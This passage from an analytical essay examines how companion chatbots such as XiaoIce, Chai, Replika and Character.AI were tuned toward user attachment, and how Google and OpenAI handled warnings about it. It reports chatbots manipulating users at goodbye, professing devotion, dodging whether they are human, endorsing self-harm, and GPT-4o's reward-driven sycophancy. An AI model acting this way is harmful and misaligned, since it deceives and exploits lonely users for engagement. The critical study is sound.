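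Funders' ideas of what counted as a research question probably mattered more. A health research council knows how to judge a proposal to study agitation in dementia, because it has a patient group, an accepted questionnaire and an end date. A proposal to study what people will expect of one another in twenty years has none of these. Money did influence which robots were available to study. Turkle traces the interest in care robots to a Japanese government projection, made more than 25 years before her 2007 paper, that the country would have too few young people to look after the old. Sparrow suspected that some roboticists had turned to the lonely elderly to give work they already wanted to do "a more noble purpose", and to get grants.

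Sociologists of science such as David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that would serve the public but isn't done because the institutions that set research priorities ignore it or leave it unfunded. Part of the missing work on social robots fits this description, and researchers in the field kept asking for it. Borenstein and Arkin expected market forces to produce robots that people would become strongly attached to, and they put "the need for scientific research" in the subtitle of *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy*. Arnold and Scheutz observed in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* that much of the existing research had one person do a task with one robot. Repeated surveys of teenagers and counts of family visits would have been ethical and not especially expensive. Researchers did not run large trials that measured emotional dependence directly until 2025, and those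 trials studied chatbots.

Nobody could ethically have tested what the Sharkeys feared most. Long studies also need a product that stays on the market, and toy robots were sold only while they were in fashion. Sony launched AIBO in 1999 and announced its discontinuation in 2006, so a researcher who planned to follow its owners for twenty years would have lost the product after seven.

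## How companion apps made attachment the measure of success

A company that sells a robot dog earns most of its money on the day of the sale and learns little about what the owner does with the dog afterwards. A chatbot runs on the company's own computers, so the company can record every message, change the program and quickly see whether people talk to it more. The makers of companion apps therefore had a continuous record of how millions of people behaved with a machine over months and years, which Turkle and the nursing-home researchers lacked. Those who published their methods used this record to increase engagement.

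A company chooses a number to measure success, such as the length of a conversation. It then runs an A/B test, in which two groups of users get different versions of the program. The company keeps the version with the higher number and repeats the test with a new pair. If attached users talk for longer, this process will tend to keep the versions that make users attached, even if nobody at the company wants that to happen.

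### XiaoIce and the number of turns

Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014, and by July 2018 it had 660 million active users in five countries. Its developers wrote in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) that their main goal was a companion with which people would form "long-term, emotional connections". They proposed to measure success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), counting one user message and the program's reply as a turn, and one sitting as a session.

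CPS = total number of turns ÷ number of sessions

Conversations with the first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns. The average reached 19 in August 2015 and 23 a year later, where it stayed. The paper compares this with 1 to 3 turns for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people, a figure from the team's own user study. The paper presents it as an achievement that people talked to XiaoIce for longer than they talked to each other.

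Much of the design invited attachment. XiaoIce kept a profile of each user's interests, job and personality, and classified the mood of each message. The team analysed the conversations of millions of people before choosing its persona, an 18-year-old girl who was "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". A skill called Comforting Me for 33 Days started when the software detected extreme unhappiness, and it had run in more than 50 million sessions. When a user remarked that XiaoIce always answered within seconds, it replied that it would do anything for him.

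Other parts of the program kept conversations going. If the user's messages became bland ("OK", "I see"), a component called the topic manager looked for a new subject. In one sample conversation, the user says he is bored and is going to bed. The program says it will dream of its favourite singer, he asks about the singer, and it soon sends him a song. In a month-long test, the topic manager added half a turn to the average session. Another component, which commented on users' photographs, doubled CPS in conversations that contained pictures. The team had trained it on comments rated automatically by how often users followed up on them.

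Zhou and colleagues knew that a count of turns is easy to inflate. A program can prolong a conversation by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people will come back to it. They therefore averaged conversation turns per session (CPS) over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users. They added skills that shortened conversations, such as weather reports, because they thought a useful companion would keep people for longer. Averaging over months is better than a simple count because it filters out tricks that people tire of, but it doesn't filter out emotional dependence, which by definition lasts.

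### How the devoted style wins

To see how the selection works, suppose a company tests two styles of reply on 1,000 users each, with one session per user. A typical user writes that she has argued with her sister.

In the practical style, the program sympathises briefly and suggests that the user ring her sister. A total of 12,000 turns over 1,000 sessions gives a CPS (conversation-turns per session) of 12.

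In the devoted style, the program tells her that it has been thinking about her, that it will always be there, and that she should tell it everything. Of the 1,000 users, 900 again average 12 turns, for a total of 10,800. The other 100 are lonely and go on for 60 turns each, for a total of 6,000. CPS is now 16,800 ÷ 1,000 = 16.8.

The devoted style wins by 40%, although nine users in ten behaved exactly as before. The company then gives it to everyone and compares two devoted styles in the next round. The team may believe it has made the program more caring, but a woman who took the practical advice and spent the evening on the phone with her sister lowered the average.

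A company can also adjust a chatbot's warmth directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) produced five variants of one language model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by changing the strength of a single adjustment. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking behavior increased in proportion to the setting, and the replies stayed coherent.

### Chai automates the choice

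Chai, a companion app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, went further than XiaoIce by having software select each reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a second program, called a reward model, to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot drafted several replies, four in one experiment, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

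To train the reward model, the company needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive, so it used customers' past behavior instead. In the simplest version, it counted a past reply as engaging if the user answered it and unengaging if not. In tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased the share of users who kept returning by more than 30%.

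Under this rule, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, so "Good night, sleep well" gets the same label as a reply that bored the user into leaving. Irvine and colleagues reasonably assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. But people may also talk for longer without enjoying themselves, and a conversation can end without having gone badly.

Other data already suggested that conversation length was an imperfect guide even to enjoyment. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a chatbot built for an Amazon competition. Users' ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point, then fell. Brinkman and Grudin found in logs from the chatbot Zo that people who had very long sessions started fewer of them, and they asked whether designers should encourage long conversations if it meant losing users sooner. They were asking about retention,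 not whether the conversations did anyone good.

The XiaoIce and Chai papers both cite Weizenbaum's 1966 article on ELIZA as an early example of the technology. The article also contains the earliest warning in this history.

### Replika sells the relationship

Customers of Replika, launched in 2017, paid partly for the bond with their companion. Its maker, Luka, advertised it as "the AI companion who cares". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that basic conversation was free, while a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could choose whether their Replika was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. They also got voice calls and, until 2023, erotic role-play. Smaller purchases changed the companion's looks, personality and knowledge. Roughly half of the users were in a romantic relationship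 with their Replika.

Many of Replika's typical users had few friends offline, lived in small towns, or were going through a bad time, such as a death in the family. Colby's argument from scarcity was about these people, and Turkle would have worried about them most. D3, a research institute at Harvard, describes interviews with 14 users who had made Replika part of their daily routine, at lunch or before bed, sometimes for hours.

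Some companions also write first. A message asking how yesterday's meeting went seems thoughtful, and it also brings a customer back to the app. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day that could open conversations this way. Twenty-two adults talked to it for a month without knowing that the researchers had given it goals for each conversation. When Day kept returning to a subject, such as how something had made them feel, people were more likely to think it had intentions, and some felt pushed. After the researchers revealed its goals and the profiles it had kept, some participants felt more in control, and others felt that someone had been manipulating them.

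De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit forums, who rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend. They rated only their relationship with a close family member higher. People who frequent a Replika forum and volunteer for a survey about it are probably among the most devoted customers, so we can't infer much from the survey about the average user. Still, their answers show that for some people Replika had become one of the most important relationships in their lives.

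### February 2023

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

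De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts that 3,784 people had written on Replika forums in January and February. Positive posts rose from 24 a day before the change to 60 a day after it, while negative posts rose from 23 to 141. The researchers found no comparable shift at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains it.

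Customers who lose a feature they have paid for will be angry whether or not they loved the product. To separate grief from annoyance, the same researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things and to rate their disappointment and mourning out of 100. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, rating each at roughly 75. But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product on the list, with a score of 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. The users were predicting their reactions to an imagined loss, and Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit them through the company's official channels. Still, they distinguished between disappointment and mourning, which makes it hard to dismiss their grief as a consumer complaint.

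The published version of the research adds a second case. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of a relationship, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Users of both said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The reaction was weaker for ChatGPT, as one would expect of a product sold as a general assistant, but it shows that a company can create such bonds without marketing a companion.

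Reddit posts can't establish a diagnosis, and the people who write them are often heavy users. De Freitas told Boles that he did not know how much of the effect came from the apps' design and how much from the users, who may have fewer friends offline. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), those who described their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the chatbot restored. That pattern fits grief, but it could also mean that unhappy people form stronger attachments.

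Scheutz had warned in 2012 that one-sided bonds leave people open to manipulation. Luka made its change in response to a regulator's concern about minors, not to manipulate users, but the change showed how much power over them the bond had given the company. Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that such a relationship really has three parties, because the provider controls what the companion is and can rewrite it without asking the user. A human friend can also change or leave, but no third party decides that for both people.

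Later updates and shutdowns have had similar effects. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 such disruptions on several platforms, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling on Reddit rose immediately afterwards. Yet no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). A company that tunes its product to keep people talking has little reason to design one.

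### Character.AI's unprofitable hours

Character.AI, founded by former Google engineers, lets people create characters and talk to ones that others have made. Messaging is free and unlimited. *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a product listing, puts the cheapest paid plan at $4.99 a month in late 2026. It also mentions voice calls and "memory pins", which let users mark things for a character to remember. Recent reviewers enjoyed the role-play but complained about frequent ads.

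Character.AI was very successful by the usual measures of engagement. Yang (2026) reports in *Character.AI破产启示录* ("Lessons from Character.AI's Bankruptcy"), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that more than 20 million people used the app each month, for an average of 75 minutes a day. But only about 139,000 of them, fewer than one in 140, paid for a subscription. Investors had once valued the company at $2.5 billion, presumably because they hoped the audience and the time it spent on the app would lead to revenue.

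Revenue did not follow fast enough. Every reply uses computing time that the company must pay for, so a devoted user who pays nothing is an expense. Character.ai spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, according to Yang. It turned to advertising, and *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad revenue grew fivefold in 13 months. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) argues that the company had made the product worse for its users and was still losing money. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, while it also faced lawsuits over harm to minors.

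This complicates the claim that companies will exploit the bond. Character.AI was very good at holding people's attention but could not earn enough from it to survive. The bankruptcy doesn't refute the claim, though, because the claim is about what companies try to do with a bond, not whether they profit from it. The incentive also depends on how a company charges. An app funded by advertisements earns something from each extra minute, though that may not cover the cost of computing. An app funded by subscriptions would do best with customers who talk little and never cancel, and affection gives them a good reason not to cancel.

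### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a customer tries to leave. It first checks whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and in two of those sets, more than half of the longest conversations did. A goodbye is useful to anyone who wants to keep people in the app, because it comes just before they leave.

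The researchers then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and announced that it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply tried to hold the user back. PolyBuzz did so in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted that it had more to tell. In others it said it felt neglected, and in a few it described seizing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, never tried to hold the user back.

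Flourish's result shows that a companion can let people leave, but the test cannot show why the others did not. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to the companies' different goals. However, several of these apps offer characters from romance and drama, and a possessive vampire character may cling to users because vampires in fiction talk that way. Tuning alone also doesn't easily explain Chai's result. The company published a method that counts the chatbot's final reply in every conversation as a failure, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five. Chai may have changed the method by 2025, or the method may have taught the chatbot subtler ways to keep people talking.

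To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either with a polite farewell or with one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
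|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five lines kept people longer than the polite farewell. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, sounds alarming, but even the most effective line kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. The participants were paid and new to Jessie, not attached users. The hint of one more thing worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on a bond. The experiments cannot show how a plea would affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

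People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment, but a count of turns records all their replies as engagement. The hint made them curious, and the more forceful lines made some angry enough to argue. Many were being polite, as Reeves and Nass would have predicted. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and one reassured the program that it had been "more than enough".

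The last column of the table suggests which lines a company would keep if it also tracked cancellations. It would probably drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, because users notice them and are put off. It would still keep the hint, a form of manipulation users don't notice, because it held people longest and did not make them any more inclined to quit the app.

### The makers' case

The makers of these apps have a serious defence, starting with what users say. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents social chatbots as a way to meet people's needs for affection and belonging, and reports that XiaoIce's users told its makers they felt supported and had a more positive outlook. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts about Replika in which many users said it eased existing mental-health conditions and made them feel less alone. Several preferred it to their friends because it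 listened and did not judge. De Freitas, whose studies provide much of the evidence against these apps, has also published experimental evidence that companions reduce loneliness. He told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se".

Makers can add that most of these customers are adults who know what they are buying. Nobody deceived Replika's subscribers into thinking it was a person. They chose "partner" or "spouse" from a menu and paid for it. Removing the intimacy, supposedly for safety, hurt them, and the company later restored it, as they had asked. People spend their evenings on novels, television and video games without having to prove that this is good for them, and lonely people have as much right to choose as anyone else.

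This is persuasive as an argument against banning such apps, but weaker as a defence of how companies tuned them. 

A user's choice to open a companion app doesn't justify replies designed or selected to keep them there after they have chosen to leave. Choice also requires knowing what one is choosing, and a subscriber who picks "spouse" from a menu doesn't know which version of the program did best in last month's test, or what the test measured.

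The testimony has limits too. In one of the same posts about Replika, a user asked whether to cut themselves with a razor and the program said yes. Replika's maker later said it had tuned its models to respond more safely. People who still use an app are also more likely to praise it than those who gave it up. And a person can feel better after every conversation while the rest of their life gets worse. For this reason, Talayeh Aledavood, whose research on companion users is described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, warns against assuming that what feels good now will be beneficial in the long run.

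### Help and dependence in the same logs

Two people might each exchange 40 messages with a companion in a single session every night. One is a widower who sleeps better because of it and has started seeing his neighbours again. The other has stopped answering her friends' calls and has tried twice to cut down. They contribute equally to CPS, retention and the number of active users.

The usual measures don't distinguish help from dependence, and they can even record recovery as a loss and growing dependence as a gain. The widower's figures would get worse if he recovered and needed the program only on Sundays, and the woman's would improve if she gave up her last friend and talked for another hour.

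Averaging over more users or more months does not solve this, because the missing information is about life outside the app. A company would have to ask people how they sleep, who they have seen that week, and whether they have tried and failed to use the app less. It would then have to reject a version that raised engagement but made the answers worse. A company with millions of users could easily afford to ask these questions, though some people would find them intrusive, and it would still need a comparison group.

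XiaoIce's developers saw part of the problem. In their paper's ethics section, they warned that the program's "perfect" personality might give people unrealistic expectations and that some "might become addicted". They asked whether a user should stay in control if she was isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce, and they cited Picard on keeping people in charge of their machines. By the standards of this history, that counts as noticing the harm claim and answering it.

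The XiaoIce paper also says that nobody should ever be confused about whether the chatbot is a machine. Yet in the conversation that opens the paper, a new user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it tells him he'll find out "after chatting with me more".

The paper reports typed conversations of up to 29 hours and 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, the developers limited each session to 30 minutes. They also suggested that the program could tell people to go to bed if they began something long at two in the morning. But users could start another session after a short forced break, and the team kept judging new versions by the number of turns.

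## Warnings inside Google and OpenAI

Like XiaoIce's developers, people at Google and OpenAI warned about emotional attachment while their own company was building chatbots or paying for somebody else's. Unlike Weizenbaum and Turkle, they could try a product before the public did and had access to the people who would decide whether to release it, but very few of them could stop a release.

Google and OpenAI decide in private how to respond to internal warnings. OpenAI has published its own account of some of these decisions, but much of the other available information comes from journalists who spoke to employees, often without naming them.

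### The chatbot Google would not release

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, began working on a chatbot named Meena as a side project. (He is not the De Freitas who studied Replika.) Google presented Meena in a 2020 research paper, and the team wanted to give people outside the company at least limited access to it. Google's leaders refused, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal story republished by Fox Business.

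The team carried on and renamed the program LaMDA. They were joined by Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He and De Freitas asked Google to open the chatbot to outside researchers, put a demonstration online, and build the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public version.

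A Google spokesman said that many reviews had kept the chatbot from wider release for various reasons, and that a research prototype is far from a reliable product that people can safely use every day. Current and former employees said that executives also feared what a public demonstration might do to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which earned most of its parent company's revenue. Some employees had worried about such programs since 2016, when Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay because users had goaded it into supporting Hitler.

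Emotional attachment is missing from all these accounts. "Safety" may have included it, but employees described worries about bias, inaccuracy and bad publicity. The refusal kept a very fluent chatbot away from lonely people for a couple of years, but it is poor evidence that Google had heeded Turkle or anyone before her.

Google had a case of the ELIZA effect among its own staff. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer, published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Google fired him, saying that his concerns lacked merit and that his disclosures had broken its rules. Lemoine says the company had been considering a release at its conference that May and dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. If so, embarrassment over the episode delayed the product. The episode could also have prompted someone to study how the public would respond to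 a program that had convinced a Google engineer it was sentient.

By then De Freitas and Shazeer had gone. They left Google in late 2021 after Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, personally asked them to stay but would not promise to release the chatbot. They founded Character.AI because, as Shazeer later said, "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google's caution thus helped move the work to a small company with less of a reputation to lose, which sold this kind of chatbot to the public as a companion app.

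Google's caution lasted until ChatGPT became popular. In February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a search engine with similar technology, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Tools built on LaMDA still had the old problems, such as recommending restaurants that did not exist. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology.

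### The April 2024 paper and the Character.AI deal

Researchers at DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, wrote about attachment in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021). The paper was published in December 2021, a month after De Freitas and Shazeer incorporated their company. The researchers illustrated one danger with an invented exchange in which an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the program claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive-behavioural therapy. They added that users can respond socially to a chatbot without believing it is human. But they listed the risk as "anticipated" and wrote that its likelihood needed further analysis.

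In April 2024, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues gave a more detailed warning in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguished rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misleads them and so weakens their ability to decide for themselves. They counted manipulation as a harm in itself, even when the result is good, much as Sparrow had objected to robot pets whether or not they made their owners happy.

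They thought chatbots made manipulation more dangerous because a program can adjust its approach after every message, and because a long relationship lets it change someone's mind in steps too small to notice. They also observed that no one reviews most of these conversations, so nobody can count on catching a problem as it happens.

El-Sayed and colleagues' criticism of existing practice applies well to companion apps. AI companies mainly tried to prevent bad outcomes, for instance with policies against text that encourages self-harm. This works in clear cases, but advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues wanted companies to look for manipulative techniques as well. They listed features that build trust, including flattery, simulated empathy and claims by the program to depend emotionally on the user. A filter for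 self-harm would miss such claims, even if a companion app repeated them to a lonely user for months.

An appendix to the paper gives examples of eight kinds of harm. In one example of physical harm, an AI persuades a user to take their own life. An earlier footnote mentions a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. In an example of sociocultural harm, an AI romantic companion persuades the user that nobody else cares for them as much, "so as to maximise engagement time".

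Harrison Dupré's *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User* presents the paper as a warning of "those exact dangers" that later led families to sue. That description is partly fair, because the romantic companion in the paper closely matches the lawsuits. But the paper is about persuasion in general, and suicide is one line in a table that also covers unsafe pesticides and bad election advice. Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose family brought one of the suits, died in February 2024, two months before the paper came out, so it could not have protected him. It was available, however, before Google's next decision about Character.AI.

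Four months later, in August 2024, Google reportedly paid Character.AI a licensing fee of $2.7 billion, and Shazeer, De Freitas and 30 of their colleagues returned to Google. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main language model.

Google has answered questions about the deal with a standard statement that it and Character.AI are "completely separate, unrelated companies" and that Google "never had a role in designing or managing their AI model or technologies". Google also says it has not used those technologies in its products. The claim about design and management may well be true, and nothing in the DeepMind paper contradicts it. "Unrelated" is harder to accept, because former Google employees founded Character.AI, and Google supplied it with cloud computing, named its product the best AI app of 2023, and then paid for a licence and hired the founders back.

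Harrison Dupré also asked whether Google's leaders had known of the research before they paid, and whether anyone had reviewed Character.AI's safety. Google declined to answer. The executives may have read the paper and judged it irrelevant, or they may never have heard of it, which is quite possible in a company that publishes so much research. If they never heard of it, the warning fell short of the lowest grade, "noticed", among the people who made the deal.

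### "This is our last day together"

OpenAI published a warning about one of its own products, GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024 that could hold a spoken conversation. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the voice became so flirtatious during a live-streamed demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. Some outside testers told the model "I'll miss you" when they had finished with it.

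OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, makes a similar remark. OpenAI had noticed testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It wrote that these cases seemed benign but called for research over longer periods. It added that users might come to need other people less, which could help lonely people but affect healthy relationships. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model's ability to remember details about its users creates both "a compelling product experience" and a potential for dependence. It said it intended to study this further.

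The warning was public and easy to find. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024), a news report, covered it on 13 August. But OpenAI tested for emotional reliance far less thoroughly than for dangers it considered more serious. It ran 100 trials to see whether GPT-4o could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and the model failed all of them. METR, an outside group, gave the model 86 more tasks to see how well it worked on its own. On emotional reliance, the system card contains only a few remarks that testers happened to make, and it lists no finding that would have delayed the release. Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so OpenAI could not have tested for it nearly as quickly, but it could have released the voice feature to a small group first and followed them.

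OpenAI kept its promise to study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which it had never done before. In autumn 2024, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness". The chatbot's voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most did worst on average.

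This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may use chatbots more. Still, it gave the researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and three employees told the newspaper that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports came in that some users had been badly affected.

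The objection to the study's rigour was reasonable as a comment on research, but it was a weak reason not to suggest a break. A company should want good evidence before it withdraws a product that many people value, but a reminder that users can dismiss is easy to add and remove, and OpenAI could have tested it on a small group.

### The update that flattered

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was markedly more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people at the expense of truth or their own interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according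 to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

OpenAI explained that in the last stage of training, the model writes several replies to a message, and software scores each one by combining "reward signals", such as whether the reply is correct, safe and likely to please. Training then makes high-scoring replies more common. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

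In a simplified example, a user shares a poor business plan, and the training software scores two possible replies from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Warm praise | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, criticism scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and praise scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so training favours criticism. If the two signals count equally, criticism scores 0.65 and praise 0.75. In this example, praise scores higher once the thumbs signal counts for more than a third of the total, even though the replies are the same and nobody has told the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

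People like a computer that praises them, as Nass and Fogg had found, and a thumbs-up button measures that response along with everything else.

The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Automatic tests of its behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before its release, thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and did not call it sycophantic. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. It decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impression, and later said this was "the wrong call".

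Nine months after the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this research part of how it decided whether to release a model. The people approving a new version therefore still had no results on emotional reliance to review.

The company then changed its rules, promising to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was the testers' judgment and the A/B tests looked good. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a set of tests for emotional reliance, which check whether a model's replies break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI was clearly acting on a warning, fourteen months after the system card. But the tests grade only the model's replies, so a model could pass while some users still grew dependent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT laboratory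 found a newer model much better at handling simulated mental health crises, but still poor at responding to users' feelings of addiction to chatbots.

### The users who wanted it back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested under the slogan #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, quotes a user whose companion was named Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another user compared the forced change to meeting a new person. Some called the model a friend, and one called it "my everything".

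The testers' "last day together" had been an early sign of this reaction, although people who join a protest campaign are probably more attached than most users. The protests also made the warning harder to act on. OpenAI could have made the model less warm before launch without taking anything away from users, but a year later the same change would have hurt the very people it had worried about, as Luka had found with Replika in 2023. A campaign to save a product also looks at first like proof of its quality to a company that judges its products by customer satisfaction.

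### Adult mode

OpenAI's next dispute centred on emotional attachment. In August 2025, the journalist Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to name a decision that had been good for the world but bad for his company's success. "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet," he replied (Fortune, 2025). According to another Fortune article (2025), he also said in the interview that OpenAI could do many things to "juice growth" that would conflict with its long-term goals, and that "sometimes we do get tempted".

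On 14 October, OpenAI introduced a council of outside specialists on users' well-being. It had eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their job as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy use. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", which means the council had no veto.

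Hours later Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and he later wrote that the company was not the world's "elected moral police". Like the defence that Replika's subscribers knew what they were buying, this is a serious argument about what adults may choose, but it doesn't address the worry that a sexual relationship with a chatbot might make it hard for some of them to choose differently later.

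OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, the members unanimously objected after OpenAI told them it would go ahead. They argued that erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had formed intense bonds with ChatGPT and died by suicide, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

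The council's point about minors could have applied to millions of users. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour rather than ask everyone for identification. The Journal reported that the software at one stage mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so the system would have let through about 12 million of them, though not all would have looked for erotica. OpenAI said that the error rate was normal for the industry, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). Even if that is true, the rate is not reassuring with so many teenage users.

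OpenAI had no comparable figure for emotional dependence. Employees also warned about compulsive use and about chats displacing real relationships, but both risks were just as hard to quantify.

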